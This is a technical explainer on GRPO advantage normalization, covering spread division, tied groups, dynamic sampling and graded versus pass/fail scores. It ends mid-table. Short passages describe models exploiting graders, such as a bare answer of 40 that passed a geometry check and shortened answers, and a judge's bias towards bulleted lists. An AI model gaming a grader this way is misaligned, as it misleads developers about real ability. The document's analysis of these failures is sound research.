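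The arcsine is an old statistical transform. Estimating a pass rate $p$ from $G$ rollouts gives a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which is largest at 50%. On the arcsine scale, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt G$ at every pass rate, so GRPO's objective measures progress in units of sampling noise. That does not make it a better goal, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transforms to the plain pass rate. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. With a single prompt, the choice would not matter, since each transform rises whenever $p$ does.

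The objective is close to $\log p$ only if the update divides the sum of the passing gradients by the number of passes. If it divides by the number of samples drawn, this is plain REINFORCE with scores of 0 and 1, and the objective is $p$. Even dividing by the number of passes only approximates the logarithm when the number of samples is fixed. At a pass rate of 1/8, eight samples give a weight of 5.25 on the gradient of $p$, where a true logarithm would give 8. The weight can never exceed the number of samples. Developers who want the exact logarithm can keep sampling until they have a chosen number of passes, which takes a long time on hard prompts.

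Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the multiplier in front of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ equal to 1 for every untied group, and the objective becomes the log-odds of passing, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Adding a large constant to the standard deviation before dividing moves GRPO's objective back towards the plain pass rate. The tiny constants that training code adds to avoid 0/0 have almost no effect, since the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33.

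With a KL penalty, the pass rate can level off below 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses pass-or-fail training with such a penalty, both with and without division. The pass rate converges to a value above the reference model's pass rate, and that value depends on the reference model's pass rate and the strength of the penalty. The penalty counteracts the advantages, so their size matters. Dropping the division makes the advantages two to three times smaller in groups of eight, so the same penalty coefficient restrains the model more and may need to be lowered.

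### Two opposite complaints about the same formula

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by the spread gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits the division. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO gives these questions too little weight. The algebra in both papers is correct, but they compare GRPO's weighting with different alternatives.

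| Pass rate | Mean-only multiplier, $p(1-p)$ | GRPO multiplier, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | GRPO relative to mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 0.218 | 4.6 |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues treat the mean-only update as correct and look at the factor by which division changes it, shown in the last column. This factor is smallest for medium prompts. *DisCO* treats equal multipliers as correct, so it looks at the GRPO column, where medium prompts have the largest values. A prompt with a 5% pass rate gets 19% of a medium prompt's multiplier under mean-only GRPO and 44% under GRPO. Medium prompts have the largest updates under both rules, but division narrows their lead.

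By *DisCO*'s own standard, Dr. GRPO worsens the imbalance between questions, because $p(1-p)$ falls off faster than its square root as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The paper mistakenly says that Dr. GRPO reduces the imbalance without removing it.

*What Broke & Why* makes the complaint about single rollouts, claiming that they get larger advantages on easy and hard prompts than on evenly split ones. That is true only of rollouts with the rarer result. On prompt C, the one pass has an advantage of 2.65, but the seven failures have advantages of only −0.38 each. The average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 on prompt B.

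Li, Lin and colleagues also tested their objection on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the multiplier, so that every untied question had the same weight. The share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster than with GRPO, and the share it never answered correctly was lower. Removing the multiplier is equivalent to dividing by the variance, so this result supports stronger division, whereas Liu and colleagues propose not dividing at all. Removing it also makes every update at least twice as large unless the optimiser cancels the change, and larger updates could explain part of the faster progress. The full *DisCO* method beat GRPO by an average of 7% on six benchmarks with a model of this size. However, it also replaces clipping and handles the KL limit differently, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of question weights.

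### How much weight division moves

The effect on a real run depends on how many prompts have pass rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems that comes with pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They used 215,608 problems, each with 64 recorded rollouts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

| Share of the total gradient | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO |
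|---|---|---|
| Extreme prompts (pass rate below 10% or above 90%) | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Medium prompts (40% to 60%) | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The calculation assumes that the vector $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has the same length on every problem, though nobody has measured that length. It also assumes very large groups. In groups of eight, the share of extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Small groups limit the shift because their smallest nonzero spread is still fairly large. A group of eight with one pass has a spread of 0.33, whether the true pass rate is 10% or 0.1%. For groups of eight with both passes and failures, dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the mean-only advantages by between 2 and 3.02, so it changes the weight of one such group relative to another by a factor of at most about 1.5. For groups of 64, the maximum factor is about 4.

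In very large groups, dividing by the spread raises the weight of a prompt with a 5% pass rate relative to one at 50% by a factor of 2.3. With eight rollouts, the expected factor is 1.33. Bay and Yearick also calculated that GRPO's expected update reaches 95% of its large-group size with 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Much of the shortfall on hard prompts comes from groups with no passes. Optimizing the arcsine objective on hard prompts requires groups much larger than eight rollouts.

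They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts with pass rates drawn from Big-Math, using groups of eight for 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the mean pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-only GRPO.

The simulation used a separate parameter to set each prompt's pass rate, rather than a language model, so learning one prompt could not affect another. It confirms that the formulas describe training when their assumptions hold. It does not test whether extra weight on hard prompts makes a language model better at them, or at anything outside the training set. Part of the gap between GRPO and the mean-only run may also come from step length. At the same learning rate, GRPO's steps on an untied group of eight are two to three times as long, so raising the mean-only run's learning rate would close some of the gap.

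### The case for leaving the division out

The case against division assumes that the developer wants the highest average pass rate over the training prompts. The mean-only update points toward that goal on average, and the divided update does not. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often rescales advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, so all prompts keep their relative weights. Using a separate standard deviation for each question changes those weights according to difficulty, which amounts to a preference that nobody chose on purpose.

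The experiments comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO do not test this part of the argument. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on MATH questions scored 0 or 1. Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing ever longer and made incorrect answers much shorter on the benchmarks. But it removes GRPO's division by answer length as well as its division by the spread, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the spread. The results also concern length far more than difficulty.

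Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, after 27 hours on eight A100 chips. They reported this as the best result at the time for a base model of that size. The result shows that training works well without dividing by the group's spread, but not that it works better than training with the division.

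### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend division as a way to give each prompt a suitable step size. In general, an optimiser has to take short steps where a function curves sharply, because the gradient there soon becomes out of date. It can take longer steps where the function is nearly flat. From this they argue as follows:

1. The curvature of a prompt's pass rate, as a function of the model's parameters, is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. It is therefore small on prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.
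2. Curvature can grow along the way. Within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, it stays below a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
3. The step size can therefore safely be proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is what division by the spread produces.
4. The resulting bound on the speed of convergence is the mean-only bound multiplied by a factor $C$, which is 2.5 times the average spread over all prompts and steps. Division has the better guarantee if $C$ is below 1, meaning an average spread below 0.4.

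The one-parameter model shows a weakness in using the spread as a stand-in for curvature. Its curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which never exceeds $p(1-p)$ in size. But at a pass rate of 50%, the curvature is zero while the spread is at its maximum. The spread gives only an upper bound on curvature, and the fourth step likewise compares guarantees about speed rather than actual speeds.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes that each prompt has only one correct answer, whereas a programming task has many correct solutions. The model must be log-linear, meaning that each answer has a fixed list of features and training only changes their weights. The algorithm must use the exact gradient and spread instead of estimating them from samples. The prompts must also be orthogonal, so that an update on one has no effect on any other.

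Ge and colleagues checked some of this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A common proxy for curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with the variance of the scores when they measured both at the same point in training, but the correlation was not significant when they measured them at different points. Gradients from different prompts were almost orthogonal at the start but became increasingly entangled as training went on. The factor $C$ stayed below 1 throughout, even during the first 100 iterations, when division made no visible difference, so a favourable bound is not enough to predict a gain.

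The most useful evidence is a direct comparison of three rules that use the same mean baseline. The first divides by each group's spread, the second divides by the whole batch's spread, and the third does not divide. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and test | Group's spread | Batch's spread | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier GSM8K problems | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
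| 1.5B, harder GSM8K problems | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7B, MATH levels 1–5 (training problems) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

For the smaller model, dividing by the group's spread beat mean-only GRPO by 2.1 to 4.2 points, even though the learning rate was the one that worked best for mean-only GRPO. It beat dividing by the batch's spread by 1.1 to 2.6 points. This second lead is the better measure of the effect of reweighting prompts, because dividing by the batch's spread also changes the scale but applies the same factor to every prompt in the batch. Results varied between seeds by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, so these leads are suggestive but far from certain.

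The three rules are indistinguishable in the last row. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 68% of its training problems at the start. Few problems still gave any signal, and those had similar pass rates, so reweighting them could change little. In another run, Ge and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on AMC, a set of competition problems. Dividing by the group's spread finished about 6 points ahead of mean-only GRPO and 2 ahead of dividing by the batch's spread, but this was one seed on a small benchmark.

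These results are consistent with the 1.5 limit on how far division can reweight groups of eight. They give a developer some reason to divide when the training set has many unsolved prompts of mixed difficulty, but little reason when the model already solves most of them. The results come from mathematics problems, two models of one family and groups of eight, and the choice would matter more with larger groups. A developer can compare the two rules by logging accuracy separately for prompts that started out easy, medium and hard, because an overall average can hide a gain on one kind of prompt and a loss on another.

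Whether the defence answers the charge of bias depends on how much the prompts interfere with one another. If their gradients are orthogonal, a longer step on a hard prompt doesn't hurt the others, and the factor can reasonably be called a step size. If the prompts compete for the same parameters, a longer step for one comes at the expense of others, and the factor acts as a preference. The growing entanglement that Ge and colleagues measured suggests that the charge is stronger late in a run than early on.

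They also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the division but removes the preference. It draws each prompt with a probability proportional to a running estimate of its spread, then divides by the spread. In theory, the two factors cancel on average, so the expected update again follows the plain pass rate. A prompt's weight therefore depends on how often it is drawn as well as on the advantage formula, and a run that draws medium prompts more often already favours them before any division. On the 7-billion-parameter model's training problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above mean-only GRPO. Each method had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. Ge and colleagues attribute the lead to the selection rule, which rarely draws prompts that the model always solves or always fails.

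## Groups in which every score is the same

The eight failures on prompt D get an advantage of zero whether or not GRPO divides by the spread. Giving the prompt more weight doesn't help, because any weight times zero is zero. In real runs, more than half of the groups can be tied like this one.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

Suppose that every rollout in a group scores $c$.

1. The group's mean is $Gc/G = c$, so each score minus the mean is $c - c = 0$. In mean-only GRPO, this is already the advantage.
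2. The standard deviation is also zero, but the small constant $\delta$ that training code adds to it turns 0/0 into $0/\delta = 0$.
3. Both terms inside the $\min$ of the GRPO formula are multiples of the advantage. They are zero whatever the probability ratio is.
4. That leaves only the KL penalty, $-\beta D$.

The value of $c$ cancels in the first step, so eight perfect programs, eight programs that don't compile and eight essays that a judge rates 0.7 all have the same effect on the model.

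At the start of a run, the model is identical to the reference model, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. Once training on other prompts has changed the model, the penalty on a tied group pulls the model back towards the reference. Without a KL penalty, a tied group contributes nothing to the update, and the model changes only because of other prompts, the optimiser's momentum or weight decay.

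*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts per problem. During GRPO training on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. This follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the training code implements the formula correctly. A problem with no success in 512 attempts can still have a pass rate of a few in a thousand, so an occasional group may have contained a success.

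Tied groups also shrink the update from the rest of the batch if the code averages over all groups. In the batch of four prompts, D adds nothing but still counts as one of the four, so the average is 3/4 of what A, B and C would give on their own.

### How often groups tie

For pass-or-fail scores, a group ties if all its rollouts pass or all of them fail. The model samples the rollouts independently, so all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$ and all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

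$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.5, the probability that every score is the same is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. With a pass rate of 0.05, it is 0.95⁸ plus a negligible 0.05⁸, or 66%. A pass rate of 0.95 also gives 66%, because swapping passes and failures doesn't change the formula.

Bay and Yearick averaged the formula over the Big-Math problems. The last row of the table gives their results.

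| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| Big-Math average | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They also drew groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded answers to each problem, and 43% of those groups tied. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either 0 or 64 times out of 64. They call these problems irreducible, meaning that no group size would help, but larger groups would break some of these ties, because a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of no success in 64 attempts.

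In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) solved the formula for the pass rate below which most groups have identical scores. This rate is 15.9% for groups of 4, 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32, so doubling the group size roughly halves the rate.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using a dataset's average pass rate underestimates the tie rate unless all prompts are equally hard. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the formula gives a tie rate of 0.8% for the average pass rate of 50%, but every group ties.

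Training logs also show high rates of tied groups. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, in which 58.8% of the 16,882 recorded steps produced tied groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes training two models to call external tools such as web services. Only about 20% of the prompts gave any signal, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

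The tie rate can rise because the model is improving. When a prompt's pass rate goes from 50% to 95%, its chance of a tie rises from 0.8% to 66%. The chance falls by the same amount when a hard prompt's pass rate goes from 5% to 50%, so the overall tie rate can fall early in a run and rise later. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, the overall tie rate climbed towards 100% as the model mastered the prompts.

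### What ties do to priorities

Once the model passes a prompt every time, that prompt's scores provide no learning signal. Updates for other prompts change the same parameters and can make the model's answers to this one worse, and training doesn't correct the decline until a failure appears in one of the prompt's groups. If the pass rate falls to 95%, a group of eight contains at least one failure only 34% of the time.

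Such slips seem to be fairly uncommon. Across most of training in the tool-calling runs, when a prompt's rollouts were all correct in one epoch (one pass through the training data), they were all correct again in the next more than 80% of the time for single-turn tasks and more than 90% for multi-turn tasks. The remaining cases may be due to chance rather than forgetting, since a prompt with a steady pass rate of 97% gives an all-correct group of eight only 78% of the time.

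Prompts that the model never solves give it no direct learning signal, however much the developer values them. For example, a developer might care most about migrating databases without losing records, and multiply the scores on those tasks by ten. If all eight attempts at a task fail, their scores are still all zero. The model can then improve on that task only through what it learns from other tasks.

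When a prompt's pass rate is practically zero, the true gradient of that pass rate is also practically zero, so the zero gradient from a group of failed attempts is not a mistake in the group baseline. Failed attempts carry almost no information about which change would lead to a success. A remedy for unsolved prompts therefore has to find rare successes or bring in information from another source, such as a worked solution or a grader that gives partial credit.

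### Changing which groups enter the batch

Larger groups tie less often, but sampling them takes proportionally more compute. On Big-Math, going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt lowers the tie rate from 44% to 17%. For mean-only GRPO, this raises the expected update only from 7/8 to 63/64 of the true gradient, so the extra rollouts mainly reduce noise. With spread division, they raise the expected update more, since at a pass rate of 5% a group of eight gets only 54% of the expected update of a very large group.

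A developer can also choose prompts by pass rate before training. Aphale and Liu sampled 16 answers to each candidate problem and kept the problems with between 1 and 14 passes. In the study of the 190 tied problems, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the researchers sampled eight answers per problem and trained only on problems with at least one pass and one failure. Compared with training on the full set, this raised the benchmark average from 37.6 to 38.1 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 46.7 to 47.6 for one with 7 billion. These gains are small and could be due to chance, but the models did at least as well without the tied problems.

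Selecting problems by pass rate cannot distinguish real successes from lucky ones. In the same study, the researchers trained a model on a single geometry problem for which an answer of 40, with no reasoning, had passed the grader. Within 58 steps, the average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%. Training on this problem would have done less harm if the scores within each group had stayed equal.

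Pass rates measured before training also go out of date. The tool-calling researchers instead skipped any prompt whose rollouts had all been correct in the last one or two epochs. This requires only a small record of past results and avoids generating rollouts for those prompts. Liu and colleagues report that training became substantially faster without losing performance when they combined skipping with a second method, which updates the model on only some of the rollouts. However, if the model forgets how to solve a prompt while it is being skipped, nobody notices during those epochs.

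The 2025 training recipe DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) uses "dynamic sampling", which discards tied groups and draws new ones until the batch is full of groups with both passes and failures. If a share $q$ of groups ties, filling the batch takes $1/(1-q)$ times as many groups, which is 1.8 times at a tie rate of 44% and 5 times at 80%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which did not involve a language model, this method raised the pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times oversampling.

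*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared DAPO with plain GRPO using the same total number of rollouts for each. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6 on mathematics benchmarks with DAPO and 49.0 with GRPO. On general reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 55.9 with DAPO and 51.5 with GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. DAPO changes other settings besides sampling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling, but it suggests that dynamic sampling's advantage depends partly on not counting the discarded rollouts.

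Discarding groups in which every score is the same, and filling their places with prompts of medium difficulty, keeps the number of useful groups in each batch steady. However, it does not stop the model from getting worse at prompts it has mastered or help it learn prompts it cannot yet solve, because those prompts are the ones replaced. If the score combines scores for several goals, the developer also has to choose which of them the filter checks.

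### Giving tied groups an advantage

Tied groups contribute to the learning signal if a fixed number replaces the group's mean as the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, every rollout in an all-pass group gets an advantage of +0.5 and every rollout in an all-fail group gets −0.5. Training therefore keeps reinforcing correct answers on prompts the model has already mastered, which helps protect that performance without extra sampling.

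A fixed reference helps less on unsolved prompts than it appears to. By the baseline argument, an equal push on every answer cancels out on average, so if a prompt's pass rate is zero, pushing down every sampled answer adds only noise. If the pass rate is low but not zero, all-fail groups push towards success on average, and they supply about a fifth of the expected update in the one-parameter model with a pass rate of 1/8 and groups of eight. But the fixed reference only changes which groups the expected update comes from, not its direction.

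RL-ZVP builds advantages for tied groups from token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The shared score sets the sign of each token's advantage, and the entropy at that token sets its size. The method needs no extra rollouts. Ding (2026) points out in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* that when every rollout in a group fails, the method can only move probability away from the failures it has seen, not towards a success. High entropy at a token also does not show that the token caused the failure.

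Kim and colleagues use a prompt's past results. For each prompt they keep a discounted count of passes, $a$, and of failures, $b$, both starting at 1. After each epoch they multiply the old counts by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and add the new results. The estimated pass rate is $a/(a+b)$. Using it for both the mean and the spread gives

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{b/a} \qquad\qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{a/b}$$

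Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and each group has eight rollouts. If all eight fail in the first epoch, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 8.5, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.24. If a prompt instead has four passes in the first epoch and eight in the second, $a$ is 10.25 and $b$ is 2.25 after the second epoch, so each pass in that epoch gets +0.47. If all eight rollouts keep passing in later epochs, $b$ decreases and the advantage shrinks toward zero.

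With equal numbers of rollouts, these pooled estimates beat plain GRPO on mathematics by 2.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. On general reasoning, the gains were 8.3 and 10.1 points. The significance tests used runs that repeated only the evaluation sampling, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the models were trained again. Kim and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ partly based on its results on the mathematics benchmarks. All four values they tried beat GRPO on the larger model, but on the smaller one, $\lambda = 1$, which never discounts old results, did slightly worse than GRPO.

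The method stores two numbers per prompt, but it needs prompts to appear more than once. In a single-epoch run, the only history is the starting counts.

Any rule that gives tied groups a nonzero advantage also removes an accidental protection against grader failures. If a test server crashes and returns 0 for a whole group of eight answers, standard GRPO gives them all zero advantage, so the false scores don't affect training. If the advantage instead comes from a fixed reference, token entropy or pooled estimates, the crash lowers the probability of all eight answers, including correct ones.

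### Helping the model to its first success

Ding's method, LSPO, gives the model temporary help on prompts where every rollout fails. At each training step it does the following:

1. It attaches a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and trains only those weights for four steps on worked solutions to the failed problems.
2. It samples the failed problems again with the adapter switched on.
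3. It puts the answers that now pass into the group in place of failed ones, and recalculates the advantages.
4. It updates the original model without the adapter, using each new answer's probability under the adapted model in the usual probability ratio, and then discards the adapter.

The original model learns from answers that a slightly modified version of itself produced, never directly from the worked solutions. Other methods put a hint in the prompt, but the model may then copy the hint into its answer.

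In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of 16, LSPO produced at least one passing answer for 4,680 of 10,864 all-fail groups, or 43%. Only 5.8% of the new answers passed, so most of these groups gained a single success. Some would have gained one without the adapter. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail 44% of the time, and a second set of 16 would then include a success 56% of the time. Ding did not test resampling without the adapter, so the 43% overstates the adapter's effect by an unknown amount.

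On four sets of mathematics problems, tested with 1, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, LSPO averaged 59.9, compared with 56.1 for the same recipe without it. LSPO scored higher on 15 of the 16 measures and tied on the other. These scores come from the best checkpoint for each measure, which inflates both methods' results. Ding also matched the two by number of training steps, so LSPO used more computation. LSPO requires full worked solutions, which many datasets lack.

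### What to log

The overall tie rate counts all-pass and all-fail groups together, so a developer needs to track the two shares separately for each type of prompt. If the all-pass share rises along with accuracy on unseen problems, the model has less left to learn from the training set, and the developer can add harder prompts or stop training. If the all-pass share rises while accuracy on unseen problems stalls or falls, the model may have found a way to exploit the grader, and the developer needs to read the passing answers.

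When the share of all-fail groups rises, the prompts have become harder, the grader is failing or the model is getting worse. Aphale and Liu describe a model getting worse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming solutions for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then started GRPO. The longest fine-tuning gave the highest pass rate before GRPO, 18.7% against 15.1% for the shortest, but the worst outcome. The chance of at least one correct program in ten attempts peaked during GRPO at 48% after the longest fine-tuning and 81% after the shortest. In one run, the pass rate dropped to 2% by step 200. Using the tie formula, they calculated that this raised the tie rate to 85%, from 19% before GRPO.

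The 85% comes from the average pass rate on 40 test problems, not from the groups in the training log. Ties can explain why the model failed to recover but not why its pass rate fell, because a group with zero advantages doesn't push the model in any direction.

Dynamic sampling leaves only groups with mixed scores in the final batch, so developers need to log how many groups it discarded to know how often scores tie. A small length penalty can give eight failed responses different total scores, so developers should count all-fail groups from the task result instead. They should also test mastered prompts separately from time to time, using more rollouts than a training group has, because performance on these prompts can decline while most of their groups still tie.

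## Choosing between pass/fail and graded scores

A grader that returns the fraction of tests passed can break the tie among the eight failed programs on prompt D. But switching to partial credit also changes which behaviour training reinforces, including on prompts where the pass/fail scores already differ.

### What each kind of score rewards

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a safe strategy, which always scores 0.6, or a risky one, which scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The developer can train on these scores directly, or set a pass mark and give 1 to every answer that reaches it and 0 to the rest.

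| Score used in training | Safe strategy, average | Risky strategy, average | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.6 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Pass mark of 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |

Mean-only GRPO moves the model towards the strategy with the higher average score. A pass mark just above the level that the model reliably reaches favours risky strategies, because a reliable 0.6 then scores zero. Setting the pass mark just below that level favours the reliable strategy, which then passes.

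For scores between 0 and 1, a simple identity connects the two kinds of score:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 P(r \ge t)\, dt$$

The average graded score equals the pass rate averaged over every possible pass mark. The safe strategy passes at every mark up to 0.6, so its average is 0.6. The risky strategy passes half the time at every mark, so its average is 0.5. Training on a graded score therefore rewards equal gains equally, wherever they fall on the scale. With ten tests, going from none passed to one adds as much to the score as going from nine to ten, although only passing the tenth produces a working program.

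The right choice depends on how the answers will be used after training. If a team can only use programs that pass every test, or samples many answers and keeps the best, a half-working answer has no value and a high pass mark fits. If people read every summary the model writes, a model that reliably scores 0.6 may serve them better than one that scores 1 half the time and 0 the rest.

Dividing by the spread complicates this for graded scores in small groups. With two rollouts, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. Training then raises the chance that an answer beats another from the same model, which can lower the average score. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.6 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second averages only 0.42, but it wins 70% of the comparisons with the first, so GRPO moves the model towards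 it. Mean-only GRPO moves the model away from it, because it wins by only 0.1 but loses by 0.5. The problem fades in larger groups, where a single answer has less influence on the spread.

### Near-ties

Suppose the grader for prompt D now returns the fraction of tests passed. One program passes nine of ten tests, three pass five, and four do not compile and score 0. The mean score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.324.

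| Rollouts on D | Score | Mean-only advantage | Divided advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 program | 0.9 | +0.6 | +1.85 |
| 3 programs | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.62 |
| 4 programs | 0 | −0.3 | −0.93 |

The scores are no longer tied, so the update makes the nearly correct program more probable. It also makes the three mediocre programs more probable, because their scores are above the group's average.

Dividing by the spread makes the squared advantages in every untied group average exactly 1. That is harmless when the scores differ because one answer solved the task and others did not. With graded scores, however, the differences can be arbitrarily small:

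| Scores in the group | Mean | Spread | Best answer, mean-only | Best answer, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.805 | 0.0087 | +0.015 | +1.73 |

Dividing by the spread gives each of the four answers the same advantage in both groups. The second group's scores are the first group's multiplied by 0.02, plus 0.8. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.8, and dividing by the spread removes the 0.02.

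If the 0.82 came from a judge model whose scores vary by 0.02 between runs, the group's scores contain no information about quality. GRPO still gives that answer as much weight as the only correct answer in a group of attempts at a hard problem. Pass/fail scores cannot produce a near-tie like this, because their smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of four is 0.433.

### How much of the update is noise

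Write each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, $r_i = q_i + e_i$. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of quality among the model's answers to one prompt and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the judge's error. If the errors are independent of quality, their share of the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When a judge's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e = 0.05$, its share of the variance in scores depends on how much the answers to a prompt differ in quality. Noise makes up 6% of the variance if the answers differ widely, with $\sigma_q = 0.2$, and 86% if they are nearly equal, with $\sigma_q = 0.02$.

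Dividing by the spread makes the noisy prompt count more in the batch. It does not change the share of noise within either prompt, since it scales quality differences and errors by the same factor. In mean-only GRPO, the noisy prompt's advantages are small, and noise accounts for 11% of the squared advantages across both prompts. With division, both prompts count equally, and noise accounts for 46%.

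Random errors mostly cancel over many groups, so they slow training more than they misdirect it, but a judge's consistent preferences do not cancel. For example, a judge might give an extra 0.02 to any answer with a bulleted list. On prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good, dividing by the group's spread turns that 0.02 into an advantage of up to 1.73 in a group of four, always in favor of the bulleted answers. Such groups become more common during a run if training makes the answers to each prompt more alike.

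Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it amplifies noise in dense scores, which can take many different values. They trained Llama models on a learned reward model's scores, multiplied by a measure of how much each answer differed from the others in its group. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 55.2%, against 48.7% with GRPO. The GRPO run kept the division and had no diversity measure, so the gap is evidence for the whole method but only weak evidence for leaving out the division.

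When a score is the fraction of responders who accept an answer, the amplification is limited to the number of responders. With ten responders, one vote is worth 0.1. If seven answers in a group of eight get the same number of votes and the other gets one more, that answer has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all ten responders had accepted it and rejected the rest. Without division, its advantage would be only a tenth of what a unanimous verdict would give it, so division amplifies the single vote tenfold relative to that verdict.

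That worst case requires all the other answers to have equal scores. If each responder accepts each answer with a probability of 0.5, chance alone gives the scores a spread of about 0.15, and one vote counts only about twice as much as it should. But near-unanimous prompts often come close to the limit. If each responder accepts each answer with a probability of 0.99, about 36% of groups of eight contain exactly one dissenting vote, and the answer that received it gets an advantage of −2.65.

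A pass mark removes most of a judge's noise for answers far from the mark and magnifies it for answers near the mark. Suppose the mark is 0.7 and the judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer with a true quality of 0.85 fails about once in 700 gradings, while an answer with a true quality of 0.72 fails 34% of the time, and each failure lowers its score from 1 to 0. Pass marks therefore work best when few answers are close to the mark.

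### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

The most thorough comparison is *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, scoring each program either by the fraction of tests it passed or by whether it passed all of them. All runs used 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates, one per batch, with no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of 403 unseen problems that the model solved completely in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

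| Model and algorithm | Pass/fail, 1 attempt | Fraction, 1 attempt | Pass/fail, 16 attempts | Fraction, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
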